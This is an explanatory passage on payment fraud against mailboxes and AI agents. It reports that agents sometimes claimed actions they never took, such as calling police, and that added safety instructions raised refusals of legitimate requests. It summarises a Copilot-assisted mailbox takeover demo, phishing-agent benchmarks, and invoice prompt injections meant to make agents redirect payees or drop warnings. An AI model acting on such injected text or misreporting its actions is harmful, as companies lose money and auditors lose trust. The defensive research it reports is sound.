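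The same detector is more useful on a narrower set of messages. Suppose one in 500 requests to change a supplier's bank account is forged. Among 1,000 requests, DistilBERT would catch both forgeries and raise about four false alarms, so about one alert in three would be real. The false-alarm rate would probably be higher in practice, because genuine requests look a lot like forged ones. A company that calls back on every change doesn't need a detector to decide which ones to check, so detection adds more for messages that no callback rule covers, such as the requests for customer reports in June 2026.

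### When the mailbox is real

A criminal who writes from a hijacked mailbox benefits from its owner's past contact with the recipient. The system built by Brabec and colleagues treats frequent past contact between two people as a strong sign that an email is harmless, and it can stop analyzing a message once it finds strong enough evidence of this kind.

Cidon and colleagues suggest looking for other traces, such as a login from an unusual place, a new rule that deletes messages, or an employee who suddenly writes to many unfamiliar colleagues. A company can look for these in its own mailboxes. But if the hijacked mailbox belongs to a supplier, the company usually can't see the logins or the rules. This case is the hardest to detect because the company has only the message and its own records.

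An AI assistant built into a mailbox can speed up an intruder's work. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a demonstration by the company's own testers. Starting from one employee's account, the testers used Microsoft's Copilot to hide login warnings, identify executives and write to the chief executive in the employee's style. The chief executive followed a link, which let the testers take over the chief executive's account too.

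They then asked Copilot about upcoming payments and learned of a $247,500 wire awaiting final approval. Copilot drafted a message asking the finance team to change the payee's bank account. The message came from the chief executive's real mailbox and passed every authentication check. In the demonstration, the finance team changed the account and sent the money.

The exercise shows that an ordinary office assistant can find a large pending payment in a hijacked mailbox, and skeptics of AI's value to criminals should take that seriously. It is much weaker evidence about how employees would respond, because Barracuda doesn't say whether the finance team were real staff who didn't know about the test. Barracuda sells protection against such attacks, but acknowledges that this one was not fundamentally new. Copilot made the testers faster but gave them no access that the mailbox's owner lacked.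 A callback to the chief executive or the intended recipient would have exposed the request as fake.

### Agents that can be persuaded

Some companies let AI agents (language models that can use tools) answer email or process invoices. A fraudster may then need to deceive the agent instead of a clerk.

*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) gave agents an email and asked them to choose an action, such as reporting it, replying or providing information. Six agents caught every phishing email from older public collections and complied with none. The researchers then used a program that repeatedly revised its instructions for writing emails, keeping changes that made a particular agent perform worse. Another model rejected instructions that produced unrealistic emails. The table shows how each agent handled the emails tuned against it.

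| Agent's model | Phishing emails detected | Complied with request |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17% | 58% |
| Grok 4.20 | 17% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% |

Each rate comes from only about a dozen phishing emails, and emails the agent merely archived or ignored count as detected. Gemini did worse on emails tuned against Qwen, detecting 64 percent of them. Only Claude Sonnet 5 detected every email in all six sets.

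The researchers also wrote general instructions and tested the resulting emails on nine other agents. Four, all using smaller or older models, detected less than 10 percent of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45 percent. The other five detected at least 91 percent, but each also reported one to five of the nine harmless emails as phishing.

Requests that seemed to continue existing work were more likely to escape detection, while those that used urgency or appeals to authority were more likely to be caught. When Tan and colleagues replaced the apparent continuity with urgency and authority, both agents they tested caught every email. Agents may therefore struggle to detect invoice redirection, which also imitates ordinary business. But the sample requests sought passwords and access codes rather than payments, and the agents only described what they would do.

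*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests a situation closer to payment fraud, in which personal agents control simulated payment, shopping and work accounts. GPT-5.4 played the fraudster in a long conversation with each agent. In 160 tasks in Chinese, the fraudster obtained money or sensitive information from GPT-6 in 16.9 percent of cases and from Qwen3-8B, a small model, in 84.3 percent. For workplace tasks, the fraudster's average success rate across the main group of models was 31.7 percent in Chinese and 65 percent in English.

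The agents seldom checked a story, even when they could. In the Chinese tasks they checked about 14.5 percent of the suspicious claims on average. The fraudster succeeded much more often in tasks where the agent couldn't reach an independent person to confirm the request.

Added safety instructions cut fraudsters' success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1 to 0.6 percent, but raised its refusal rate for legitimate requests from 45 to 55 percent. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B against simulated fraudsters, which cut the success rate against it from 84.3 to 38.8 percent. The trained model refused far fewer legitimate requests, only 5 percent, and verified and completed 77.5 percent of them.

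Agents sometimes reported actions they hadn't taken, such as calling the police. In accounts payable, an agent might record a callback that never took place, so auditors should compare the agent's notes with the phone system's log.

### Instructions inside an invoice

A fraudster can also attack an agent by hiding instructions in a document it reads, a method called prompt injection. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for protecting AI agents, describes an invoice with hidden text that makes a finance assistant replace the supplier's account number with the fraudster's. If the company uses the assistant's output to schedule payments, the money goes to the wrong account without anyone asking to change the account number.

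The false instruction may look like an ordinary explanation. In a test case from *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), an agent compares invoices with a supplier list and purchase orders. A planted note attributes mismatched account numbers to a past bank migration and is meant to make the agent drop its warnings. A clerk might accept the same excuse. *GreyZone* (2026), which tests a banking assistant, includes a sensible rule that text in an invoice must never count as permission to change who gets paid. These are test cases and possible attacks rather than known thefts, but they show that comparing records is reliable only if the agent can't accept the sender's own explanation for a mismatch.

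### Decisions an agent should not make

An agent can run the same comparison on every invoice, which few clerks would do without occasional lapses, but its judgment may be less consistent. In *How Many LLMs Does it Take to Classify a Suspicious Email?*, Bartell (2026) gave ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini identical prompts and emails in six runs, and ChatGPT's scores and classifications varied widely. Ordinary software is therefore safer than a model for enforcing callbacks.

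Agents also create a risk of shared mistakes. Two clerks may react differently to the same fraudulent email, but companies that use the same agent with similar instructions could all fall for it. A criminal could buy access to the underlying model and practice on it first. This risk is plausible because the general instructions in AgentPhishing worked on four agents that had not been used to develop them.

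Companies can still benefit if they let an agent stop payments but not start or redirect them. The agent can match invoices to orders, flag a new account number and hold a payment for review. A mistaken hold delays a payment, but the company can lose the whole amount if an agent wrongly changes the account.

Staff should keep control of changes to a supplier's bank account or contact details, the first payment to a new account, and any exception to the rules. *A2AS* likewise suggests read-only access for the agent and human confirmation of bank accounts. The person confirming should make the callback rather than rely on the agent's summary, which may repeat the forged request. For the same reason, an agent shouldn't count as one of the two people required for dual approval.

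Password resets for suppliers, which gave the impostor in Portland a way in, belong under human control too.
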